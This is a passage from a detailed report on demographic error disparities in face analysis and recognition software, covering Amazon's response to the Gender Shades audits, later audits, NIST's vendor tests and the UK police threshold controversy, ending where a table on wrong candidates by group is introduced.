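Amazon disputed the re-test as soon as it appeared in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He called the paper misleading, mainly because it tested facial analysis but described its purpose as exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". Rekognition offered both facial analysis and facial recognition, but Wood argued that they used different technology and different training data, so a mistake about someone's gender did not show how often the software would match that person to a stranger.

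This objection is correct about what one can infer. Raji and Buolamwini later warned against assuming that progress on gender classification carried over to other tasks. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* gives another reason for caution, because it found that pairs of different people were less likely to produce a false match when the software had misclassified the gender of one of them. But Amazon also sold gender classification, and the objection does not excuse a 31% error rate on that task.

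The researchers also replied that the public should worry about more than recognition. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a US House committee, Buolamwini (2019) described recognition as one of several related tasks involving faces. Software that estimates skin type or gender can help police profile people without identifying them. She cited a report that IBM had used New York police footage to develop video search by hair colour and skin tone. However, finding out whether recognition had similar disparities required a direct test, which NIST ran later that year.

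Wood also objected that the results depended on the confidence threshold, which the paper had not stated. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, supported Amazon on this point, saying the study overstated the problem by ignoring confidence levels. IBM's two figures, 3.5% and 17.0%, show how much the choice of threshold can matter.

A high threshold removes doubtful answers but does not correct them. Suppose a classifier mislabels 46 of 271 women. If a 99% threshold leaves 200 women with a label, 7 of them wrong, its error rate falls from 17% to 3.5%. The other 71 women now get no label, and if this rarely happens to lighter-skinned men, the software still works less well for the women. A fair report would give both the error rate and the share left unlabelled for each group, but neither Amazon nor IBM published the share left unlabelled. Wood recommended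 the 99% threshold for police using face recognition and named no threshold for gender classification.

He also objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested a version from before a major update in November 2018. This was true, so their results described the product of August 2018 and perhaps not the one on sale in January 2019. He said Amazon had run the new version on more than 12,000 photographs, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnicities. With that many people in each group, a gap of 30 percentage points would have been obvious. But Amazon published neither the photographs nor the error rates, so outsiders could not tell whether the result was due to the update, easier photographs or a stricter threshold.

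Wood also reported a recognition test, in which Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. This is weak evidence that the software worked equally well for everyone, because it includes neither the number of correct matches the software missed at that setting nor a breakdown by group.

The dispute continued into the spring, when at least 25 prominent researchers, some employed by Google, Facebook and Microsoft, asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police (Metz and Singer, *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*). IBM, by contrast, described "a very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019).

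### Results on other tasks

By October 2019 Amazon's gender classifier was much better, at least on photographs of celebrities. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, built a benchmark from 80 of them, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, with 10 smiling and 10 unsmiling pictures of each person. They tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that had not been in either earlier audit, on five tasks: classifying gender, estimating age to within eight years, naming the celebrity, spotting a smile and finding the face in the picture. Each cell below gives overall accuracy, followed by the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the four groups. (For finding the face, the first number is average precision, a related measure.)

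| Company | Gender | Age | Name | Smile | Finding the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 99.9% / 0.3 | 74.1% / 29.5 | 98.7% / 3.9 | 79.9% / 8.0 | 93.6% / 4.3 |
| Amazon | 99.8% / 0.5 | 58.4% / 29.1 | 87.3% / 6.7 | 94.2% / 9.8 | 99.3% / 0.8 |
| Clarifai | 86.0% / 19.1 | 55.2% / 11.2 | 95.0% / 10.5 | 56.2% / 3.0 | 99.3% / 0.5 |

Microsoft's gender accuracy corresponds to one mistake in 1,600 pictures. Clarifai had a gap of 19 points, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results. Companies that auditors had already named for gender classification now did better on it than Clarifai, which was new to the audits. This matches the pattern in the re-test and has the same weakness, since nobody had measured Clarifai earlier. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, reports that auditors also found worse performance on people with dark skin in five commercial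 image-tagging products.

Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed their accuracy gaps on gender, but both were about 29 percentage points less accurate at guessing the ages of darker-skinned women than those of the group they did best on. Raji and colleagues suggested that audits may push companies to fix only the task that auditors have publicly tested.

That is plausible, but the age results are hard to interpret. Nobody had measured the same gaps before the audits, so they might have been shrinking too. The groups also differed in average age, from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men, and Raji and colleagues said they could not tell how much of a disparity came from age. Twenty pictures of one celebrity are also much less informative than pictures of twenty people. All three products were worst at judging smiles on lighter-skinned men, so the gaps did not all favor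 the same group.

Improvements may also depend on clean photographs. *Two-Face* (2021) reports an audit of Amazon, Face++ and Microsoft that included deliberately altered photographs. Amazon and Face++ had their largest disparities on photographs with a newsprint effect, while Microsoft had no disparity in gender classification on one of the photograph sets.

### The costs of an audit

Including more people from a neglected group in a benchmark also exposes more of them. The celebrity collection that Raji and colleagues used had far fewer photographs of Black people than of White people, so filling equal quotas made each picture of a Black celebrity about twice as likely to end up in the benchmark. The celebrities had not agreed to this, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them.

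Companies that set out to repair their data face the same problem on a larger scale. IBM published Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million images intended to help developers measure and reduce such disparities. The images were photographs that Flickr users had posted under permissive licences, and neither those users nor the people pictured had consented to their use for face recognition. Raji and colleagues also describe a start-up that had a commercial reason to improve accuracy for darker-skinned people. To do so, it made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces, through sources that included street cameras and a national database.

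Publicity also made auditing harder. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its public service, and after the re-test Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall. Both steps kept some developers away from flawed products, but business customers could still be using software that outsiders could not access or could no longer afford to test.

Raji and colleagues opposed proposals to treat a good audit result as permission to deploy software, arguing that it shows only that the software passed on the tasks and groups tested. They did consider a bad result a reason to stop. They also took up Gebru's earlier doubt about whether gender classification was worth perfecting at all.

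### Skin, hair and make-up

Microsoft and IBM each reduced the errors by changing the training data and the model together. Neither published enough detail for outsiders to separate the effects of the two changes, so the repairs did not establish what had caused the errors.

The IBM study that confirmed the re-test figure was also the first close look at causes. Muthukumar and colleagues began with skin colour. They separated brightness from colour in each photograph and found that nearly all the variation between lighter and darker skin was in brightness. This let them lighten or darken the skin in a portrait without changing the face, hair or clothes. One method shifted the brightness of the skin by a fixed amount. The other, which was slower but more realistic, adjusted the whole range of brightness to match another person's skin. They then sent the altered portraits to Watson.

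Changing the skin tone of the faces hardly affected most of Watson's scores, which ran from 0 (certainly female) to 1 (certainly male). Lightening moved the score by no more than 0.1 for 87% of darker-skinned women under the simple method and 77% under the realistic one. Of 212 darker-skinned women, 5 were classified correctly only after lightening with the simple method, and 9 with the realistic one. Darkening the lighter-skinned women caused no new errors under the simple method and two under the realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect.

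"Minimal" slightly understates the effect. Watson had initially misclassified about 37 of the 212 women, so the realistic method corrected roughly a quarter of the errors. That method also produced a small but statistically significant average change in score. In addition, brightening a finished photograph cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record in a dark face. Still, if skin colour were the main cause, lightening should have corrected most of the errors, but about three quarters of them remained.

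Hair looked more promising. Of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women whose hair the researchers examined, 29 had short hair. Watson's accuracy for women was as follows:

| | Darker-skinned | Lighter-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women, at 72% against 46%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the difference in hair length contributed. They imply an accuracy of about 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women, a gap of 15 points. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, with the same accuracy for each hair length, their overall accuracy would have been about 84% and the gap 11 points. Hair length would then account for a little under a third of the gap. (The estimate is only approximate, because the paper gives overall accuracies of 82.5% and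 98.5% elsewhere.)

To test hair further, Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the photographs to show only the face and trained new classifiers on them. The gap persisted. One classifier was correct for 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women, and a stronger one for 82% and 98%. The researchers took this as evidence that hair was unimportant. The result shows that a gap can arise without hair, but a classifier trained on images without hair has to rely on other cues, and Watson, which was given images that included hair, may have used it heavily.

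In their last experiment, a program searched each photograph for the smallest set of features that, shown alone, would still get the same label. For women it picked out lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suspected that the software had learned from photographs of celebrities, who wear more make-up in pictures than most people do. Average differences in the shape of lips and cheekbones between women of European and African descent could then add to the errors.

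This part of the evidence is the weakest. The researchers could not see inside Watson, so they used a simpler classifier of their own, which was right about only 70.5% of darker-skinned women. Their search shows which features were sufficient for an answer, but they did not test whether changing a woman's lipstick or cheekbones changed the answer. They also worked for IBM, one of the audited companies, although they blamed gender stereotypes in training data, which is hardly a defence of the industry.

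For *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, researchers generated series of matched artificial portraits in which one attribute varied while the others stayed as constant as possible, and asked people to judge them. A conventional comparison of real photographs had pointed to gender and skin colour as sources of error, but the experiment pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. This agrees with the IBM team's findings on skin colour but not on hair. The tests used research classifiers, so they can't establish what the commercial products relied on in 2017.

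The experiments suggest that skin colour itself is a poor explanation for most of the errors. Gender presentation, especially hair and perhaps make-up, better explains which women the software misclassified, and facial shape likely contributed too. These cues probably caused errors because of the training data, as Buolamwini's thesis had suggested, and including equal numbers of men and women in that data would not by itself prevent this. Adding darker-skinned women who look like film stars might therefore help less than adding women of every skin colour from more occupations and cultures, which is close to what Muthukumar and colleagues recommended. Only the companies could confirm this account, by retraining the 2017 models with one change at a time.

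### Limits on sales, and the end of Microsoft's gender labels

In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial injustice and policing, the three large American companies limited their face recognition business. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis software. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition's face recognition for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a federal law regulated it. The audits had helped build the case for such limits, since campaigners and Amazon shareholders had cited them for two years. But the companies acted within days of one another at the height of the protests, so the error rates alone probably don't explain their decisions.

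These are the companies' own policies, which they can revise, and they have since diverged. Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 and set no end date. Five years after Microsoft set its condition, Congress had still not passed such a law. IBM's exit was narrower than it first sounded. In 2023 the company took on a contract for a British government biometrics platform whose planned later stages included face matching for immigration officials and police.

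Microsoft went further on gender classification in June 2022, when it announced that its Face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotion and several other attributes, including hair and make-up, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft kept some of these functions for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes their surroundings to blind people. Microsoft's gender classifier had been the most accurate in both follow-up audits.

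## The US government's tests of face recognition

*Gender Shades* left open whether software that recognises people also makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. NIST could find out because developers from around the world already sent it their face recognition software for testing. In December 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published NIST's results in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, mostly companies, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

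The algorithms were prototypes, and some may never have gone on sale. NIST ran them as submitted and did not examine how the developers had trained them, so the results show where error rates differed but do not explain why.

### The photographs and the threshold

The photographs came from four collections that US government agencies had built up in their ordinary work.

| Collection | Photographic quality | Information on ancestry |
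|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | Good | Race |
| Applications for immigration benefits | Good | Country of birth |
| Visa applications | Good | Country of birth |
| Travellers entering the United States | Often below standard | Country of birth |

Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a substitute for race where they had no record of it. They limited this part of the analysis to 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration, such as Poland, Ghana and Vietnam. Two people born in Poland are much more likely to have similar ancestry than two people born in France or the United States. Country of birth is still a coarse substitute, because a country such as Nigeria has several large ethnic groups that the data cannot separate.

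For the main test of false positives, the researchers compared 442,019 application photographs with 441,517 photographs of other people, or about 195 billion pairs. They ran 126 verification algorithms on all of the pairs. They gave each algorithm a single threshold, at which it had falsely matched about 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people in a separate run on mugshots.

Most real systems use one threshold for everybody, and it is important that tests do the same. Many academic studies instead set each group's threshold to produce the same false positive rate and then compare false negatives, so they cannot find a difference in false positives between groups.

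### False positives by region, sex and age

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the application photographs, rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, slightly lower for those born in South Asia and Central America, and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe.

One of the more accurate algorithms came from Imperial College London. When it compared strangers of the same sex and country of birth, it falsely matched about 1 in 22,000 pairs born in Poland and 1 in 420 pairs born in Vietnam, a fiftyfold difference. Among men aged 35 to 50, the rate was about 1 in 30,000 for Poland and 1 in 150 for Somalia.

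Women had higher false positive rates than men with most algorithms and in most of the collections, usually by a factor of 2 to 5. Children and elderly people also had higher rates than middle-aged adults. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians had higher rates than White people, although the exact order depended on sex and the algorithm.

Some algorithms from Chinese developers, including Hikvision, Dahua and Yitu, were an exception, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. A few of them did better on East Asian faces than on White faces.

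False positive rates also depend heavily on which strangers a tester compares. Older tests paired people at random, so they might compare a young Polish man with an elderly Korean woman, whom even poor software would rarely confuse. An impostor using a stolen passport would do better to choose one from somebody of the same sex, age and origin. Within each country, pairs matched in this way produced more than ten times as many false positives as random pairs did. An average over random pairs therefore doesn't reliably show how well a system will keep out impostors.

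### False negatives by group and photograph

False negative rates, the share of true matches that an algorithm misses, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3. They varied more between algorithms, from below 0.5% to above 10%. Women often had slightly higher rates than men, but there were too many exceptions for a general rule.

The groups with the highest false negative rates differed between the sets of photographs. In the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates and Black people the lowest. In the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates, especially if they were older.

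Grother and colleagues linked this reversal to image quality. In the late 1990s the FBI asked NIST how best to take mugshots, and the resulting guidance accounted for both dark and light skin. Border officers have less time and less control over the lighting. The low rate for Black people in mugshots might also be unrelated to race, since police may have taken their successive photographs closer together, leaving less time for their faces to age.

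Ageing makes face recognition especially error-prone for people first photographed when young. In *Face Recognition*, a talk to computing researchers, Grother (2026) presented results for a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police. The algorithm failed to recognise 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after they were first photographed in their early teens. It was most accurate for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60.

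### Why better photographs reduce only one kind of error

Shadows, an awkward angle or ten years of ageing can cause a false negative, in which the software fails to match two photos of the same person. Good photography therefore prevents many false negatives and shrinks the gaps between groups. In comparisons of application portraits, false negatives were so rare that Grother and colleagues had difficulty measuring any difference between groups. Poor photography can also create a gap even when the software itself does not. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle.

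Good photography does much less to prevent false positives than false negatives, because a sharper picture does not make two similar-looking people less similar. NIST attributes most false positives to the anatomical similarity of the faces. It adds that an algorithm may give a whole group higher similarity scores if the developer's training photographs included too few people from that group. Software trained on few Vietnamese faces, for example, may rely on features that many Vietnamese people share.

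The Chinese algorithms' results support this explanation. If East Asian faces were more alike than others, software from every country should confuse them more often. But the evidence is indirect, since NIST knew where the developers were based but not what was in their training data.

If software gives a group higher similarity scores for both pairs of strangers and true matches, the group will have more false positives and fewer false negatives at a common threshold. Black people had this combination in the mugshot tests, and researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology had found it in an earlier study. Counting only false negatives would have made the software appear to work best for Black people.

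### Small rates in large searches

When a search compares a photograph with every person in a large database, even a tiny false match rate can add up. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard model: if *f* is the rate for a single comparison, the chance of at least one false match among *N* strangers is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. For a database of 1,000,000 people:

| False match rate *f* | Chance of a false match in one search |
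|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% |

In this search, the difference between the first two rates means nearly 10 false alarms per 100 innocent people instead of 1. People unlocking a phone would not notice the same difference.

The formula treats everyone in the database as equally likely to be mistaken for the person in the photograph. In reality, false matches are mostly with people of the same sex and from the same region. NIST therefore extends the model to several groups. For a person from group *i*, the chance of a false match is approximately

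*f*(*i*,1) × *n*(1) + *f*(*i*,2) × *n*(2) + …

where *n*(*j*) is the number of people from group *j* in the database and *f*(*i*,*j*) is the false match rate between the two groups. (The approximation holds while the total is small.)

The make-up of a database can thus hide a difference between groups or enlarge it. Suppose *f* is 1 in 100 million within group A and 1 in 10 million within group B, and the software never confuses an A with a B. In a database of 900,000 As and 100,000 Bs, the chance of a false match is about 0.9% for an A and 1.0% for a B. The software is ten times as likely to confuse two Bs as two As, but the database holds only a ninth as many Bs. If it held 500,000 of each, the chances would be about 0.5% and 4.9%. The number of people affected also depends on how often the operator searches for members of each group.

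NIST cautions that "a significant minority" of search algorithms do not follow this model. With some of them, the false positive rate stays almost constant as the database grows, and the differences between groups also shrink. This is possible because a search, unlike a single comparison, measures how strongly the photograph resembles everyone else in the database. Software could, for example, discount a high score if the same photograph also scored highly against many other people.

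### The industry's reading of the 2019 report

These unusual algorithms became central to the argument over NIST's findings. Grother and colleagues wrote that some developers had supplied highly accurate search algorithms whose differences in false positives were "undetectable". Early in 2020, ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* used this finding to argue that the best algorithms were "neither racist nor sexist". The Security Industry Association, a trade group, has also emphasised it.

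ITIF rightly pointed out that NIST accepts software from anyone and that the worst algorithms had false negative rates as high as 99%, so a summary of the whole field poorly describes what a careful buyer would get. Ratios can also make tiny differences sound large. An algorithm from the Dutch company VisionLabs missed people from Somalia four times as often as people from El Salvador, but it still missed only 0.63% of the Somalis. ITIF's case is strong on false negatives, since the 17 leading verification algorithms it examined missed at most 0.49% of Black women and 0.85% of White men at a common threshold.

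The claim about false positives is much less general than it sounds. ITIF ranked search algorithms by how often they put the right person first, and examined ten of the top twenty. NIST named Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as the developers whose algorithms had undetectable differences or stable false positive rates. Only one algorithm, NEC-3, was both on NIST's list and among ITIF's ten. It was by many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested, so an algorithm can combine high accuracy with nearly equal false positive rates. But ITIF itself reported that six of the ten had more false positives for Black men than for White men at one threshold and fewer at another, so their differences were detectable even though the direction varied.

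NIST's finding also applied only to searches. For verification, ITIF cited results at thresholds that gave White men a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. At those thresholds, more than half of ITIF's 17 leading algorithms had rates no higher than 3 in 10,000 for Black men, Asian men and White women. Those rates could still be three times the rate for White men, and the comparison omits Black women and Asian women, although women generally had higher rates than men. The 17 included the Imperial College algorithm, which had the fiftyfold difference between Poland and Vietnam.

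Another of them, from the company Camvi, had a false positive rate 13 times as high for American Indian women as for White men at one threshold. ITIF noted that this was still barely more than one false match per 10,000 comparisons. That is a small risk for a single passport check, but in a search through 10,000 American Indian women at the same threshold, the chance of a false match would be about 63%. An operator would choose a stricter threshold for searches, which would lower that chance, but the risk would still depend on how many comparisons the system makes.

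The search results by race came from mugshots, and NIST used no pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. NIST set the thresholds for these results so that White men had false positives in 0.3%, 3% or 30% of searches. Equal rates under those conditions do not guarantee equal rates with blurred stills from a shop's camera or at a much stricter threshold.

ITIF estimated how the best software might perform in practice. Police and other agencies in San Diego had made 25,102 searches of a database of 1.8 million mugshots in 2018. ITIF assumed that half of these searches were for people in the database, and that the threshold allowed one false positive in every 1,000 searches for people who were not. NEC-3 would then have produced about 13 false positives and 33 false negatives that year. These numbers are low, but they depend on the photographs being as good as NIST's mugshots, and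 ITIF did not estimate how the 13 false positives would be divided among groups.

Many police searches also have no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for an examiner to review, so every search for a person who is not in the database produces false candidates, whatever that person's race or sex. Grother and colleagues considered differences in the algorithm's false positive rate immaterial here because the outcome depends on the examiner's judgement, which they did not test.

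### Whether greater accuracy has narrowed the gaps

In 2019 Grother and colleagues observed that developers entered NIST's tests mainly to show low false negative rates. The researchers planned to publish results in a way that would also reward equal false positive rates across groups. NIST's current verification table gives each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio between those two rates.

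That ratio can swing widely if the best group has very few false matches. NIST therefore also compares the highest rate with averages over all the groups, including the geometric mean, which a single very high rate raises less than it raises an ordinary average. If four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 100 false matches per million comparisons, the highest rate is about 4 times the ordinary average but about 32 times the geometric mean.

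Face recognition has become much more accurate overall. Grother illustrated this in the 2026 talk with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match. Such improvements reduce false negatives, and when few people are missed, false negative rates can't differ as much between groups.

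The operator sets the average rate of false positives by choosing the threshold, so a more accurate algorithm does not automatically have fewer of them or spread them more evenly. Grother's talk included false match rates for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, which can be compared with those of the Imperial College algorithm from 2019. NIST set both thresholds for the same nominal rate of 3 in 100,000, and the figures are for pairs of men born in the same country.

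| Country of birth | Imperial College, 2019 report (ages 35–50) | Innovatrics, 2026 talk (ages 20–35) |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Kenya | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,550 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 1,600 |

The newer algorithm did considerably better on Chinese and Vietnamese men, and its gap between Vietnam and Poland was about 15-fold, compared with 44-fold for the older one. Its results for Ghana, Kenya and India were little different, and it still falsely matched Ghanaian men about 15 times as often as Polish men. If it follows the usual pattern for sex and age, its ratio across all 50 groups would be even larger. The two algorithms came from different developers and were tested on different age groups, so comparing them cannot establish a trend for the whole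 industry.

Current search algorithms also have large gaps in error rates between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test on a database of about 350,000 people from Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. In the examples it highlights, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. In another example, the rates were no more than three times those for Eastern European women.

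Part of the contrast between the first two examples comes from the make-up of the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Under the simple model, and assuming that nearly all false matches were within a group, adjusting for these numbers would reduce the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raise the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. The software would then be almost as bad at distinguishing West African women from one another as it is with East Asian women.

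A chart in Grother's talk covers 38 search algorithms and the same eight groups. At the thresholds used, about one in every 400 to 500 searches for an Eastern European woman falsely matched another woman from her region. For East Asian women, the rate was about 1 in 100 or higher with 34 of the 38 algorithms, and 1 in 16 in the example Grother pointed out. One algorithm had a rate of about 1 in 1,600 for East Asian women, lower than its rate for Eastern European women. Large gaps are therefore common in current software but avoidable, as they were in 2019.

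The latest verification results appear to follow the same pattern. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the leading algorithms had changed but the differences between groups had persisted.

Greater accuracy lets operators choose a stricter threshold without missing many more true matches. If the operator of the Innovatrics software lowered the average false match rate from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and the ratios between groups stayed the same, the rate would fall from 1 in 1,550 to about 1 in 46,000 for Ghanaian men and from 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 720,000 for Polish men. Everyone would face fewer false matches, but Ghanaian men would still face about 15 times as many as Polish men. Grother and colleagues found in 2019 that the pattern across countries was very similar at any threshold, so a stricter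 one is unlikely to remove the disparity.

In 2019 nobody had formally specified how large a difference in errors between groups was acceptable for any use of biometrics. Grother and colleagues suggested that the limit should depend on how errors affect people in each use. They also advised owners of face recognition systems to test their algorithm on their own photographs. British authorities later commissioned tests of the software that police there use.

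## Police searches in Britain and arrests in the United States

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, which are taken of people detained at police stations and held in the Police National Database. Officers use these searches to identify people in images from shop cameras, doorbells and phones. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, supplies the software, which comes from the German company Cognitec.

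The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the test, and the government published the results on 4 December 2025. Police were using this software daily, whereas developers send prototypes to NIST. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the version tested, 5.5, came out in 2020, and Cognitec had since reached version 5.9.

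### How the laboratory tested the software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test on photographs of 401 volunteers, whom the Metropolitan Police in London had recruited in 2022 from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. Each volunteer posed for a formal custody-style portrait and for snapshots taken with a phone and a camera, and nearly all of them took selfies. The testers then searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. (The police category "Asian" covers people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, so the results are not directly comparable with NIST's for East Asia.)

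In 3,513 of the searches, the database held the volunteer's own portrait, and the software was supposed to find it. In another 3,914 searches, the testers left that portrait out, so any match was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned anyone with a score above the threshold.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but the photographs were much better than most that police use. They were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most subjects faced the camera.

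### False matches per 1,000 searches

The laboratory reported false positive rates at five thresholds, and the rate was zero at the strictest, 0.90. For the other four, the table shows the laboratory's percentages as the number of searches, out of every 1,000 for people not in the database, that would return at least one wrong person.

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
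|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Asian men | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| Asian women | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
| Black men | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| White women | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| **Everyone** | 2 | 27 | 131 | 326 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of wrong results per search was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The figure for Black volunteers combines a rate of 0.4% for men with one of 9.9% for women, so reporting results by ethnicity alone would have greatly overstated the problem for Black men and understated it for Black women. The rate was also higher for volunteers in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

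These rates come from few people. The volunteers included 60 Black women, and the laboratory's standard error implies a plausible range of about 50 to 150 wrong results per 1,000 searches. For White volunteers, the rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, as happens when one person accounts for every false match. Press reports that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women therefore rest on one White woman's photographs. The ratio could easily have been 50 or 200, though the direction of the difference is not in doubt.

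The ratio also shrinks as the threshold falls, even though false positives become more common for everyone. At 0.70, Black women had about five times as many false positives as White women, but the difference was 567 per 1,000 searches, compared with 98 at 0.80.

A very strict threshold also produces disparities between groups. At 0.90, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. It missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. Police using that setting would have wrongly accused no one in this test, but they would have failed more often to identify Black suspects, and perhaps left more crimes against those suspects' victims unsolved.

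### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police leaders knew about the problem more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the events in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches in searches for women, Black people, and people aged 40 or under. The Council ordered the threshold raised to a level at which the bias was much smaller.

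The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and police leaders reversed the change the following month.

The Council acknowledges in its documents that the higher threshold had reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender. The documents also record the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The police case for a low threshold depends on the checks made after a search. The Home Office says that a trained operator examines every potential match, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police look for other evidence before acting. If those checks work, a low threshold adds a few minutes of work for each wrong candidate but reduces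 the risk of missing a match that may identify a rapist.

Critics consider a wrong candidate much more harmful. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and said wrong matches also waste police time.

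The figures of 56% and 14% cannot settle this argument, because they count both correct and incorrect potential matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removed more than 99% of the false positives and only 2.4% of the true matches. If the same held for police photographs, most of the leads that disappeared in 2024 would have been false. But a blurred still from a shop's camera gets a lower score than a posed portrait of the same person, so a strict threshold may also have removed many correct matches. The laboratory notes that operators may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

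The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that about 2% of Police Scotland's 4,006 searches in 2023–24 gave a positive match. A small share of these searches used a separate database of child abuse images, and other forces may do better. If anything like 2% is typical, officers dismissed or failed to confirm the great majority of the potential matches the software returned. A 2% success rate would also mean about 500 identifications a month across the country, so the police did have useful identifications to lose.

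The Home Office and the Council refused to disclose the threshold now in use. The Home Office did say that, at this threshold, over 99% of searches for someone in the database find that person. In the laboratory's results, any threshold of about 0.80 or lower achieves that rate. Across that range, false positives run from 27 to more than 300 per 1,000 searches, so the 99% figure gives almost no indication of the risk to innocent people.

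Regulators had not known about the bias either. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, learned of it only the week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the statement, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said that meaningful oversight required such research to be published promptly.

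By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to the Council's documents. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. The APCC (2025), the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

### Who ends up on the list

A false match in such a search harms someone whose picture is in the database and who becomes a possible suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. As in NIST's tests, most wrong candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the person searched for, so the risk to each group depends on both the software and how often police search for members of that group.

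To estimate the combined effect, the laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as the people police arrest. The second column below comes from the arrest counts it used. The third shows the estimated makeup of the wrong top-ranked candidates at a threshold of 0.70.

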